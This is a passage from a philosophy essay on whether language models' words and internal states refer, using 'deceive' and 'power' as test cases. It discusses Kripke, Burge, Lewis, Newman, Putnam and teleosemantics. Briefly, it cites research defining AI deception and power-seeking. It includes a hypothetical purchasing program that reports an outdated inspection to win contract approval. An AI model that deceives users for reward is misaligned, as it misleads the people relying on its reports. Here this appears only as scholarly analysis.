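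Koch then draws on Christian Nimtz's account of paradigm terms, which are words that apply to a thing because of its relation to actual samples. "Water", for example, applies to whatever is the same liquid as a certain sample in the actual world. Sally Haslanger similarly argues that the strategy works wherever the samples belong to a relatively objective type, and that such types exist in society as well as in nature. Koch's examples of social kind terms include "money", "woman" and "point guard". He argues that a model's training plays the role that a speaker's intention plays in Kripke's account. Green rejects this approach in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, and Koch has since defended it.

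He does not discuss "power" or a verb such as "deceive". Nobody knows of anyone introducing either word by pointing to a sample, but the same is true of "water", and Mandelkern and Linzen treat the naming ceremony as an idealisation. The important question is whether the samples determine which new cases the word applies to.

"Power", in the political sense, seems to fit fairly well. People agree that ministers, judges and gang leaders have power, but they disagree about what it consists of: the right to give orders, the means to punish, or influence over what others want. They test each proposal against the agreed cases, much as chemists tested theories of water against samples of it. The agreed cases may not share a single type. If they don't, Haslanger's condition fails and "power" refers to several things, both for human speakers and for a model that inherits the word from them.

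"Deceive" fits this account less well. Suppose historians discovered that most of the famous swindlers had believed their own stories. People would probably conclude that these swindlers had deceived fewer people than everyone thought. If "deceive" worked like "water", they would instead conclude that a deceiver need not disbelieve what he says, just as people who had thought water was an element came to accept that it was a compound. What "deceive" refers to seems to depend more on a condition about the deceiver's beliefs than on the samples.

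This does not prevent a model from inheriting the word, because Kripke allowed people to fix a reference by description as well as by pointing, and others can pass the word on in either case. But it does mean the argument from paradigm terms is the wrong one to use for "deceive". If a speaker can refer to deception while misunderstanding the condition for deceiving, it is because Burge was right about words like "arthritis".

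### A model that misapplies "deceive"

Suppose a minister tells a committee that a bridge has passed its inspection, not knowing that the inspectors have withdrawn the report he is relying on. A model summarises the hearing and writes that the minister deceived the committee. The model consistently uses "deceived" for any statement that leaves others with a false belief, whether or not the speaker knew the statement was false.

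On Burge's view, the model's "deceived" refers to deception, and its summary is false. On a view that ties reference to the description a user associates with a word, the model's "deceived" refers to something broader, roughly causing a false belief, and the summary is true. If the model searched an archive and reported forty deceptions, of which fifteen were honest mistakes, it would have made fifteen errors on the first view. On the second, it would have correctly counted forty cases of the broader kind.

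People treat one another in the way Burge describes. When a child says "You lied!" to a parent who was merely wrong about the weather, the parent answers "I didn't lie, I made a mistake." The parent takes the child's word "lie" to have its usual meaning, which excludes honest mistakes, and so rejects the accusation as false. Readers of the model's summary would presumably do the same, taking it to accuse the minister of something he did not do.

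Inherited reference is compatible with only so much error. Burge's patient has many correct beliefs about arthritis, and Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some ability to draw the usual inferences may be necessary for reference. If the model applied "deceived" to rainfall and soup, it would be hard to maintain that it was referring to deception and was merely wrong about it. The standard of correctness is also looser for "deceived" than for "arthritis". English speakers say that appearances deceive, although appearances have no intentions, so a defender of the model could claim that it had overextended an existing use.

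The second step of Burge's argument is also harder to repeat for a model. His patient picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation and reading, so he could have had the same history in a community that used the word differently. A model's training text is a large part of the record of how its community uses words. People who applied "deceive" to honest mistakes would have written different novels and court reports, and the same training procedure would have produced a different model. The model would be the same only if its training text happened to contain nothing that separated the two uses. This is easy to imagine for a rare technical term but not for "deceive", so a model that confuses deception with mistakes has probably failed to learn a distinction that was in its text.

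### What would show that a model defers

Burge's patient shows his deference in how he responds to the doctor's correction. He withdraws his claim and carries on asking about his thigh, rather than answering that the claim is true in his own sense of "arthritis".

A model may also withdraw its claim about the minister when a user objects, but this is weak evidence by itself. Training on people's ratings can reward agreement for its own sake, and a model that gives way to everybody is not deferring to the community's use. In a better test, one user could tell the model that honest mistakes are not deception, and another, in a separate conversation, could tell it that only written statements can deceive. A model that defers should accept the true correction and resist the false one, or at least request support for it. It should also apply the true correction to cases the user did not mention,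 such as a doctor who misreads a chart and reassures a patient. And it should treat its earlier claim about the minister as false, whereas a model with its own, broader sense of the word would maintain that it had only used the word differently.

Even a model that passed this test might not retain the correction. Koch notes that most current models do not add users' messages to their training data, so what a model learns in one chat does not carry over to the next.

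Training could be said to supply the lasting deference, since it pulls the model towards the community's use of words, but it pulls equally towards the community's errors. If newspapers often accused honest ministers of deception, a model that made the same accusations would predict the text better. The patient's doctor corrected him about which ailments are arthritis, whereas next-token training does not distinguish between what people write and what is true.

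### The objection from water and oxygen

Gary Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), argues that the history of a word does not in general explain what it refers to. His argument relies on a theory of explanation on which every "why" question has a built-in contrast, and a good explanation has to cite a difference between the contrasted cases. Paresis, for example, is a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis. If John has paresis and José and Maryan do not, the fact that only John had untreated syphilis can explain why he has it rather than them.

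The history of "water" passes this test for some contrasts. It explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because only H2O was present when people on Earth used the word. But it does not explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because oxygen was present each time too.

Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could supply the missing difference, since they do not call a flask of pure oxygen "water". But chemists also use "water" for what comes out of the tap. If the rest of us defer only to what they say in scientific exchanges, an account of reference must explain what limits our deference to those exchanges. Even in those exchanges, what counts as "water" varies. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept a mixture of isotopes that would ruin a more sensitive experiment. Ostertag concludes that history alone cannot replace speakers' attitudes in an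 account of reference.

The same difficulty arises for "deceive", and is perhaps greater. Every lie that people have called a deception was also an act of speaking and usually an attempt to persuade, so the word's history connects it to all three.

The best reply uses the distinction between fixing a reference and passing it on, which Koch draws for other purposes. Ostertag's question about oxygen concerns how "water" acquired its referent. People settled that long before anyone built a language model, probably because they were interested in the liquid and meant to name it. On this reply, history only passes on the reference that people created, so the reference doesn't have to be fixed again for the model, just as Luke doesn't have to work out why "Peano" named the man and not his coat.

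The reply requires Mandelkern and Linzen to give up their stronger claims that a word's history grounds its reference. It also doesn't address another of Ostertag's points, that on Kripke's theory each link in the chain depends on someone's intention to preserve the reference. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle would stop models from referring if they could have such intentions, or if reference turned out not to need them, but he doubts that either is true.

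### The objection that words refer only through minds

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, make a more general objection. They are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in the minds of speakers. They allow that the causal story suits names and natural kind terms, but deny that it generalises to the rest of the language. Every word has a history, but they think the histories of "democracy" and "love" lead back to concepts, not to things in the world. The same presumably applies to "power" and "deception". They also mention words such as "here" and "us", which need a speaker with a location and companions.

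Haslanger's account offers an answer about "democracy" because people have applied the word to particular states with particular ways of choosing governments, and these exist in the world even though it takes concepts to classify them together. The same is true of the committee's false belief about the bridge and the minister's ability to dismiss his officials. The inheritance view is limited when it comes to "here" and "us", but this limit does not affect "deceived".

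The deeper part of Baggio and Murphy's objection is that people, not words, refer, and that they can do so because of mental structures that models lack. They add that even if the outside world helps determine what a word refers to, the speaker's mental states determine how it refers. An externalist can accept much of this about the people who wrote the training text. If those people's habit of deferring to one another ties "arthritis" to a disease of the joints, the externalist can still ask whether that tie extends to text that a model produces from theirs.

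Baggio and Murphy come close to saying that a model's words inherit reference from human speakers. They want people to be able to check whether a model's biography of Peano or its summary of research on electrons is true, and they worry that this would be impossible if the model's words had no connection to their subject. They suggest that the summary can be about electrons without the model referring to electrons, because human language already has a word for them. For names and kind terms, this is close to the view of Mandelkern and Linzen, who also attribute reference to the words and not to the model. The remaining dispute is over whether to call the connection "reference" when no mind of the right sort produced the sentence.

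### Reference without competence

If the inheritance view is correct, we need to know very little about a model to determine whether its words refer. Luke refers to Peano while knowing nothing about him. By the same reasoning, a model's "deceived" could refer to deception even if the model could not distinguish a lie from a slip of the tongue.

Baggio and Murphy ask about a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. Their example becomes stricter if somebody transcribes the trails and the transcript matches an ordinary training corpus letter for letter. Training on the transcript and on the human text in the same way would then produce two models with identical parameters, which would answer every question about the minister identically. On the inheritance view, only the words of the model trained on human text could refer, because nobody had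 ever used the ants' sentences to talk about anything.

So the history that supplies the referent cannot explain why a model applies "deceived" to one minister and not another, or whether it keeps track of what the committee believes. Both depend on what training built into the model, and the copy has all of that too.

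## The view that a word's role fixes its meaning

The model trained on the ants' sentences connects "deceived" with "lied" and "believed" exactly as the model trained on human text does, but on the inheritance view those connections don't affect whether its words refer. Other philosophers think a word's meaning comes mostly from its conceptual role, the pattern of inferences and associations that link one concept to others. On this view, a text-only model could learn much of the meaning of "deceived" without experience, since text is full of such links.

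### Meaning as relations among concepts

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) applies this view to models. Bender and Koller had argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meanings because it has no access to what words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill object that this argument assumes reference determines meaning, which they think is wrong even for people. Someone can think about an accordion the size of an aphid, although none exists. A treaty stays in force even if someone destroys the paper it is written on, so the paper isn't what matters about it.

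Their main example is "postage stamp". Most stamps are small pieces of printed paper, but a country could issue stamps made of clear glass or stamps that exist only online, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Nobody considered all these cases when learning the word, but people can still tell that these would be stamps, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. Similarly, the equation *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them, and most people who understand it can say little about what a force ultimately is.

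Piantadosi and Hill think text can convey these relations because people's concepts guide what they write. They compare a model to an astronomer who works out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity causes. They also cite a result that measurements of one changing quantity are sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a dynamical system with several dimensions. The comparison shows that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could recover from text, but it doesn't show that text contains enough. They think researchers have to find that out by examining how a model's internal states relate to one another.

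The examples are better evidence about meaning than about reference. Piantadosi and Hill list "justice" among the words with no discernible referent, but this is plausible only if a referent must be an object rather than a property or a kind of act. They still treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, and they add that someone who has the right relationships among concepts can determine what a word refers to. Whether a text-only model can refer to deception through the word's role depends on this last claim. So does a related theory that internal states represent whatever shares their structure.

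### The Ramsey–Lewis method

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, the philosopher David Lewis (1972) used an idea of Frank Ramsey's to explain how a word's role could determine what it refers to. Lewis imagines a detective who tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. The detective says that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, among other things. The guests have never heard these names before and know only what the detective has told them. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then "X", "Y" and "Z" refer to Plum, Peacock and Mustard.

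Lewis first writes the theory as one long sentence and separates the new words from the old ones, which the audience already understands. He then replaces each new word with a variable and puts "there are things such that" in front, which gives the theory's Ramsey sentence, "There are an X, a Y and a Z such that…" Finally, he lets each new word name whatever fills its place, provided that only one set of things fits the whole theory. If *T* stands for the theory and *t* for the new words, his definition is *t* = the one *x* such that *T*(*x*).

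To apply this to "deceive", imagine a learner who understands "believe", "intend", "cause" and "false" but has never met the words "deceive" and "trust". A friend tells her that deceivers intentionally cause others to believe falsehoods they do not believe themselves. The friend adds that people are easier to deceive when they trust the deceiver, and that they trust him less once they discover the deception. The learner replaces "deceive" and "trust" with two variables, *R* and *S*, and looks for a pair of relations that fits everything her friend said. With a longer list of such remarks, only deceiving and trusting might fit.

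The method works even though the two words depend on each other, much as someone can solve *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 4 although neither equation alone gives *x* or *y*. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues had their learner look up one word at a time, so she needed outside help with every circle of definitions. A learner who solves for several words together can manage some circles without that help, but she still has to start with some words she already understands.

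Lewis allowed for mistakes in the theory. If the detective gets the time of one visit to the attic wrong, his names still refer to the people who best fit the story, as long as they fit it well enough. "Deceive" would likewise keep its referent if victims turned out to trust their deceivers as much as before. In 1972 Lewis was inclined to say that if two sets of people fit the story equally well, the names refer to nobody. By 1984 he thought that in such cases a word refers equally to both candidates.

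He also applied the method to mental words. He suggested collecting everything everybody knows about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour affect one another, and treating this as the theory that introduces words such as "pain". People could then treat "believe" and "intend" as new words too, and define them together with "deceive". The old words would have to include words for what people perceive and how they move.

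### Formal definitions of deception

Agency-related concepts suit this treatment because researchers can state much of each concept's role exactly. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. A minister deceives a committee about a bridge if he intentionally gets its members to believe that the bridge is safe, it is not safe, and he does not believe that it is. If he believes the bridge is safe because he is relying on a report that the inspectors have withdrawn, he is not deceiving the committee.

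By contrast, *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) describes a definition of lying that requires the speaker to believe the statement false but does not require anyone to be deceived, so a lie that the committee sees through is still a lie.

Other researchers define deception without intention, because it is unclear whether AI systems have intentions. *AI Deception* (2023) counts a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), describes a signaler whose signal leads a receiver to form a false belief and act on it, to the signaler's benefit. A purchasing program that reports an out-of-date bridge inspection result, and scores well when the committee signs the contract, could meet the 2025 definition without containing anything like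 a belief that the bridge is unsafe. Without such a belief, it would not have deceived anyone by Ward and colleagues' definition.

These definitions describe different relations, so at most one can be exactly what "deceive" stands for in ordinary English. Ward and colleagues' definition fits the ordinary word better, since people stop accusing someone of deceiving them when they learn that the person made an honest mistake. The broader definitions are useful for measuring what AI systems do to their users.

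### A formal definition of power

Philosophers often describe power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turn this into mathematics. They consider an agent that moves between states, each of which gives it some reward, and they let the rewards vary to represent different goals. The power of a state is the average, over these goals, of the best the agent could do from there:

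POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for the present state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the greatest total reward available from *s* onwards. *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot control where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

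In the simplest case, the agent makes one move to a final outcome and stays there. Each outcome has a value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An official who can only go home has a power of 1/2, the average value of a single draw. A minister who can open the bridge, repair it or demolish it can choose the most valuable of three outcomes. The chance that all three values fall below some number *x* is *x*³, so the best of them averages 3/4. With *n* outcomes the average is *n*/(*n* + 1), so two outcomes give 2/3 and nine give 9/10.

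The result depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal is to reach a particular dead end, an agent already stuck there has as much power as possible. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by considering every way of swapping the rewards among the states. If one state offers all the options of a second state and some extra ones, at least as many of these arrangements favour the first as favour the second.

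The definition leaves out much of what people mean by "power". A hiker with three paths to choose from gets the same 3/4 as the minister, although nobody has to obey the hiker. The calculation can include the officials' obedience as a fact about which outcomes the minister can reach, but the definition doesn't distinguish authority from bribery or persuasion. It also measures one agent's options, not what others lose because of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense takes power away from other agents.

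Ward and colleagues' definition of deception has similar gaps. It covers both a friend who lies about a surprise party and a minister who lies about a bridge, but doesn't indicate who is to blame. It describes the victim only as someone with a false belief, although victims also lose trust, feel foolish and go back over what they were told. A formal definition captures a small part of a word's role in text. People write about all these other aspects of deception constantly, so defenders of conceptual role could add them to the theory.

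### Newman's objection

A theory could describe a role in complete detail and still not settle what fills it. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world. Demopoulos and Friedman (1985) reconstruct the argument in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. Suppose all we know is that some relation gives the world a certain structure. Any collection with enough things in it can be arranged to have that structure, so we have learned only how many things there are. Russell conceded in a letter that he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself".

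Suppose Ann deceives Ben, Ben deceives Cara, and there is no other deception among the three. The relation forms a chain with two links. Someone who knows only that "deceives" stands for a relation with this structure among these three people can't tell which of six sets of pairs it stands for, because three people can be arranged in a chain in six orders (3 × 2 × 1). If the word didn't have to be about people, it could also stand for a relation among three teacups.

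A learner who has only a list of pairs can't tell which relation it records, even if the learner knows who comes first in each pair. Suppose Ann deceives only Ben, Ben deceives only Cara, and Cara deceives no one. If the three are sitting on a bench in that order from left to right, "sits immediately to the left of" holds for exactly the same pairs as "deceives".

Philosophers disagree about how much the argument proves. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) argues against concluding that a Ramsey sentence tells us only how many things exist, since an ordinary Ramsey sentence keeps its old words, which still describe the world. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes knowing merely that some relation exists from knowing the pattern of that relation, which is far from trivial. So a model could know a great deal about how deceptions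 are organised, and answer questions about them well, even if nothing in its knowledge determined that they were deceptions. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, suggests that knowledge of structure may be the most anyone can hope for. If so, people have the same problem as language models.

### Putnam's permutation

Hilary Putnam later showed how to change what words refer to without changing whether any sentence is true. With the same three people, "Ann" could refer to Ben, "Ben" to Cara and "Cara" to Ann. "Deceives" could then refer to a new relation, *Q*, which holds only from Ben to Cara and from Cara to Ann.

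| Sentence | What it now says | True or false, on both readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ann deceives Ben | *Q* holds from Ben to Cara | True |
| Ben deceives Cara | *Q* holds from Cara to Ann | True |
| Cara deceives Ann | *Q* holds from Ann to Ben | False |
| Nobody deceives Ann | *Q* holds from nobody to Ben | True |

Adding more sentences doesn't help, even if they report who believes, says or regrets what, because the same swap works for those verbs. The problem also affects logical words. Piantadosi and Hill remark that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way. But swapping true and false throughout the table for "and" gives the table for "or", so the pattern fits both words until something settles which value is true.

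No conversation with a model could reveal such a swap, because the model would write the same sentences either way. The same is true of people, yet nobody seriously thinks that the human word "deceives" refers to *Q*, and Putnam didn't either. According to PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, he meant the absurd result to count against metaphysical realism, a philosophical picture of truth. So if human words have definite referents, something besides the truth of sentences must determine those referents. Whether a model's words have definite referents then depends on whether the model has that something too.

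### Fixing some words first

Newman's problem arises when every word, or every word for something unobserved, becomes a variable at once, which Lewis's method never required. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he answered a proof by John Winnie that theories always fit more than one set of things. Winnie's proof let the meanings of some old words vary, while Lewis held them all fixed. In the example, if the names and the words "intends", "believes" and "false" keep their usual referents, then neither *Q* nor the seating order is the relation of deceiving. Sitting to someone's left does not involve intending them to believe anything.

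This reply succeeds for a person who already has those words. But Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, admitted that the method explains only how to get more reference "if we have some already". If we define the whole vocabulary at once, there are no old words to fix the meanings of the new ones. A text-only model that starts from random numbers seems to be in this position.

A language model might get its first few words with referents in two ways. It might inherit them from human speakers, as Mandelkern and Linzen propose. But if it can inherit "believe" and "intend", it can presumably inherit "deceive" in the same way, so role would not be needed to give "deceive" a referent. Or it might begin with words for text itself. A model receives sentences directly, so its connection to what "sentence", "answer" and "repeat" stand for does not depend on a description. It could then use these words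 to pick out the writers of those sentences and the beliefs that explain why the writers contradict each other.

The second route resembles Russell's reply to Newman. Russell said he had always assumed that one relation, roughly overlap in space and time, could hold both among perceptions and between perceptions and unperceived events. Demopoulos and Friedman find this unconvincing without a better account of which relations people are acquainted with. Anyone who says that the reference of "sentence" is fixed for a model needs a similar account, because receiving sentences is not obviously enough to have a word that refers to them.

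### Natural relations

Lewis thought the missing constraint lay in the referents themselves. Most of the classes that logic allows are miscellaneous collections, and only a few, the natural ones, correspond to real similarities and differences. Lewis adopted G. H. Merrill's suggestion that natural classes are better candidates for reference, but he made this a matter of degree. He could refer to the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, but it is a poor candidate. On his view, the right interpretation best balances making what people say true against giving their words natural referents.

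This counts against *Q*, which is only a list of two pairs. But Newman had anticipated an appeal to real relations and showed how to construct one to match any list. If Ben is given a card numbered 1, Cara a 2 and Ann a 3, then *Q* holds from one person to another exactly when the first person's number is one lower. Having a number one lower than someone else's is a real relation, as is sitting to someone's left, and both may be more natural than deceiving, which involves intention, belief and falsehood.

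Naturalness therefore works poorly on three people and a single verb, but better on a large theory. A seating plan can match one chain of deceptions by luck, but it won't also match the claims in millions of documents about motives, discoveries, apologies and court cases unless we reinterpret all the other words to fit. The more words we have to reinterpret, the less natural the interpretation becomes. A model trained on a great deal of text therefore has an advantage over a learner with a short list of facts.

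Critics doubt that the constraint is legitimate. Newman thought it absurd to treat a relation's importance as one of the basic qualities of the world. Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty in 1928 and proposed treating the idea of a natural relation as part of logic, which Demopoulos and Friedman also reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* reports Demopoulos's further objection that theories can make significant claims about relations that are not natural. Lewis could accept this, since he allowed a word to have an unnatural referent when there is good reason. The word "power" may need that allowance, because if authority, wealth and influence have no single thing in common, one of them might be a more natural referent than the mixture people actually talk about.

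### Causes, and "just more theory"

Many philosophers would rule out *Q* because it doesn't cause people to use the word. People say that Ann deceived Ben because of something she did to him, not because of a list of pairs. Putnam replied that this causal requirement is just more theory. If somebody adds "words refer to what causes people to use them" to everything else people say, a swap can also reinterpret "cause" and "refer" so that the added sentence is true even with the wrong referents.

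Lewis, following Michael Devitt, answered that Putnam had confused stating a constraint with meeting it. The constraint requires a word's referent to have the right causal connection to the word's use, whatever anybody says about causes. A language model can't create this connection by writing that real deceptions caused its use of "deceive", but if real deceptions led people to write the reports in its training text, the connection exists whether or not the model mentions it.

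The causal constraint handles the seating plan and the numbered cards better than naturalness does, because the plan and the cards played no part in why people wrote about deception. But Ostertag's objection still applies, because causes alone do not separate deceiving from speaking or persuading. A word's role can help separate them. People say that honest speakers persuade but deny that they deceive, so persuasion fits the role of "deceive" badly. For words such as "deceive", causal history and role therefore work better together than either does alone.

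Lewis's preference for natural referents and the causal constraint lead to different conclusions about the model trained on the ants' transcript. Deception fits the role of the model's word "deceive" as well as it fits the role of ours, and it is just as natural a referent. If role and naturalness are enough, the model's word refers to deception even though the ants' trails had no causal connection to any deception. If reference requires such a connection, the word refers to nothing, however well the model distinguishes lies from mistakes.

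## The view that internal states refer through their function

The word "deceived" in a model's output might get its referent from English speakers. But suppose researchers find a pattern of activity inside the model, D, that appears whenever a text involves one person deceiving another. Nobody has ever used D to talk about anything, so if D is about deception, something other than speakers' usage must make it so. According to one family of theories, an internal state represents something only if it is causally connected to that thing and has a history that gives it the function of carrying information about it.

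### The frog's mistake

A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark things that fly past, which are usually flies. If somebody tosses a pellet past the frog, the same visual state triggers the same snap, and the frog swallows the pellet. Most people would say the frog made a mistake. But pellets cause the state as reliably as flies do, so a theory based only on causes would imply that the state stands for flies or pellets, and that the frog made no mistake.

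In the 1980s Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed a theory called teleosemantics. On this view, selection or training gives a state the function of carrying information about something, and the state represents that thing. Snapping at small dark things helped earlier frogs survive because those things were usually flies, which they could eat. The frog's state therefore has the function of responding to flies, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood although it also makes a noise. A thing can fail to perform its function, so the theory can explain errors, such as a frog snapping at an inedible pellet. Defenders of the theory still disagree about whether the frog's state is about flies, food or small dark moving things.

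A model is shaped by training rather than by natural selection. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who treats learning from feedback as comparable to natural selection. Both preserve some dispositions and eliminate others depending on their results.

### Two conditions for an internal state

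Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this idea to language models by setting two conditions for an internal state to refer to a thing. The information condition is that a causal relation makes the state a sign of the thing, as smoke is a sign of fire. The selection condition is that evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it carried that information.

Some cells in the visual cortex meet both conditions. Edges in the scene cause them to respond, and later stages of vision use the response to find things such as food, which is why evolution kept the cells. In Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people see the outline of a triangle that nobody drew, the cells can respond where there is no edge and so misrepresent the scene.

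A text-only model can meet the information condition only indirectly. For example, a fraud leads to an investigation, the investigation leads to a court report, and the report leads to a change in the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept such chains because people also depend on them, for example to talk about enriched uranium. In a Brains Blog post about the published paper, however, they say that a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends entirely on other people's contact with the world.

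Williams points out a difficulty with these chains. People often write about things that are absent, false or fictional, so a word is often a poor sign that its referent is present. For example, the word "deceived" appears in "She has never deceived anyone", which describes an absence of deception. D would have to respond to more than the word to carry much information about deception.

### What training selects for

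Training a model to predict text seems to give its states a function that concerns only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore base their main argument on the later stage in which developers reward some answers over others. If developers reward factual accuracy, a state that helps the model give true answers persists because it carries information about the world. The model need not be very accurate, since a state can have a function it often fails to perform. Coelho Mollo and Millière think rewards for helpful or harmless answers also depend on the world, but consider accuracy the clearest case.

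They argue more tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. People can describe one situation in many ways, so a model that tracks the situation can predict all these descriptions more efficiently than one that memorises them. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its internal states encoded the position on the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then altered the model's activations so that a square encoded as "yours" became "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

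Othello has fixed rules, so every list of legal moves is good evidence about the board. Ordinary text follows no such rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction alone to produce states about the world only in limited domains. They also suggest that examples in a prompt can give a state a function that lasts only while the model works on that prompt.

### Why senses are unnecessary and word relations are insufficient

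An early version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper describes an imaginary implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Engineers train a network on recordings from millions of people until it can predict the next few seconds of anyone's life. The network would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could require, but, like a text-only model, it would have learned only from records of people's interactions with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensorimotor grounding is neither sufficient nor necessary for reference.

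On this account, a robot body can give a language model's states new referents only if the robot's successes and failures change the model. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into steps and a robot carries them out, but the results never change the model, so its states gain no new referents. Newer systems learn from images, language and movements together, and training strengthens states that help the robot pick up the right object. These states can acquire functions through physical success, so a body may help even though reference does not require one.

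Relations between words are not enough to determine what the words refer to, because many different networks of words can be internally coherent. Coelho Mollo and Millière think something outside the network has to explain why a system has a network that fits our world, a point close to Newman's objection. They make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they support. "Deceive" is not a word like this, because it refers to something people do to one another.

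### A fraudster in a story and a liar in a negotiation

A model's training could include a story about a man who sells shares in a silver mine he knows is empty. Keeping track of what he knows and what his buyers believe would help the model predict that he will change the subject when a buyer asks to visit the mine. If D does this, then D might have a function according to the argument from prediction. But the story is fiction, so nobody was actually defrauded, and training rewarded the model for predicting what the author wrote. If a careless author had instead shown the man believing in the mine on every earlier page and then called him a fraud, training would still favour a model that predicted the word "fraud".

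Another model might buy second-hand generators by exchanging messages with sellers, some of whom lie about how many hours a machine has run. After each purchase an engineer reads the meter, and the training procedure rewards the model for not having overpaid. D makes the model ask for service records or refuse to buy. If training strengthens D because it indicates that sellers are lying, D meets both conditions. D then misrepresents an honest seller as lying if his muddled writing activates it.

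Even in the second model, D's function may not be exactly to track deception. A seller who has misread his own meter costs the buyer as much as a liar does. If the reward depends only on the price, training favours a state that responds to false claims, whether or not the seller knows they are false. For D to track deception in particular, the model would have to gain from distinguishing liars from people who are mistaken. It would if it dealt with the same sellers repeatedly, since someone who lied about one generator may well lie about the next, while someone who misread a meter may be worth buying from again.

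Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility in their post that models' states have partly or fully "alien" contents, which do not match human concepts. For example, D might track sellers whose messages tend to cost the buyer money, a category that includes liars, boasters and careless people.

The generator example also shows how this view differs from the inheritance view. If a model were first trained on the ants' transcript, its words would have no history of use. If it then learned to negotiate with real sellers, D could acquire the function of tracking the sellers' lies, even if the model's words still referred to nothing.

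### The objection that people supply the meaning

Many rewards come from people's judgements of the answers, so they depend on the facts only indirectly. A rater who does not realise that a press release is false will reward a summary that repeats it. If raters regularly make the same error, training favours states that track what raters believe rather than the facts. This problem is worse for deception than for capital cities, because raters are most likely to miss successful deceptions.

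Some critics think the dependence on people defeats the argument. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that their problem remains unsolved. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on their post, objects that people supply the meaning from outside by writing the training text, choosing what to reward and interpreting the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a model's states come to have meaning from whether they have it. People also learn what most of their words mean from others, and nobody concludes that their thoughts have meaning only for an interpreter.

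The reply answers the complaint about dependence, but another reader's comment on the post shows that the two conditions are easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also choose the internal states of simple automatic controllers because those states guide successful behaviour. By the same reasoning, a state in a heating controller might represent room temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they do not think that edge-detecting cells understand edges. But it would follow that D could be about deception even if the model understood lying no better than a heating controller understands temperature.

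### The problem of distance

When a seller decides to lie and writes a message, the message is turned into tokens, and the tokens activate D. The problem of distance is that D carries information about each of these steps, so it might represent the lie or only a way of writing that is common among liars. The same problem arises for the frog, because light from the fly makes a pattern on the frog's retina before it affects the state that triggers the snap. According to teleosemantics, the frog's state represents the fly rather than the retinal pattern, because the snap survived by catching flies, which the frog can eat.

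The same answer counts against the claim that the states of a model trained only to predict text refer to things in the world, because the model's success in training depended on the text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most go on writing "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is then wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to produce the most likely next word. Similarly, if an inquiry cleared a minister of deceiving a committee but newspapers went on calling him a deceiver, "deceiver" would be the wrong description of him but still the right prediction of the text.

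Williams thinks a model's training determines its task. A model trained only on prediction has the task of producing likely words, because prediction reinforces likely text even when it is false. Reinforcement learning from human ratings can also give a model the task of answering truthfully, because it can penalise answers for being false.

However, the task doesn't determine what every internal state represents. To predict what someone with a poor knowledge of geography would write, a model could start with the actual capitals and then introduce suitable mistakes. Williams allows that some of its states would then represent the real capitals, even though its task was only to predict text. Similarly, a model could use a state about the silver-mine owner's false claims as a step towards predicting his next excuse.

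### When a matching structure represents something

Another view connects internal states with the world through their structure. A structural correspondence pairs the items in one structure with those in another so that the relations between items match. Rats, for example, have place cells, each of which is active mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity matches the layout of the places. In several models of navigation, the rat uses this pattern to work out the shortest route to a goal.

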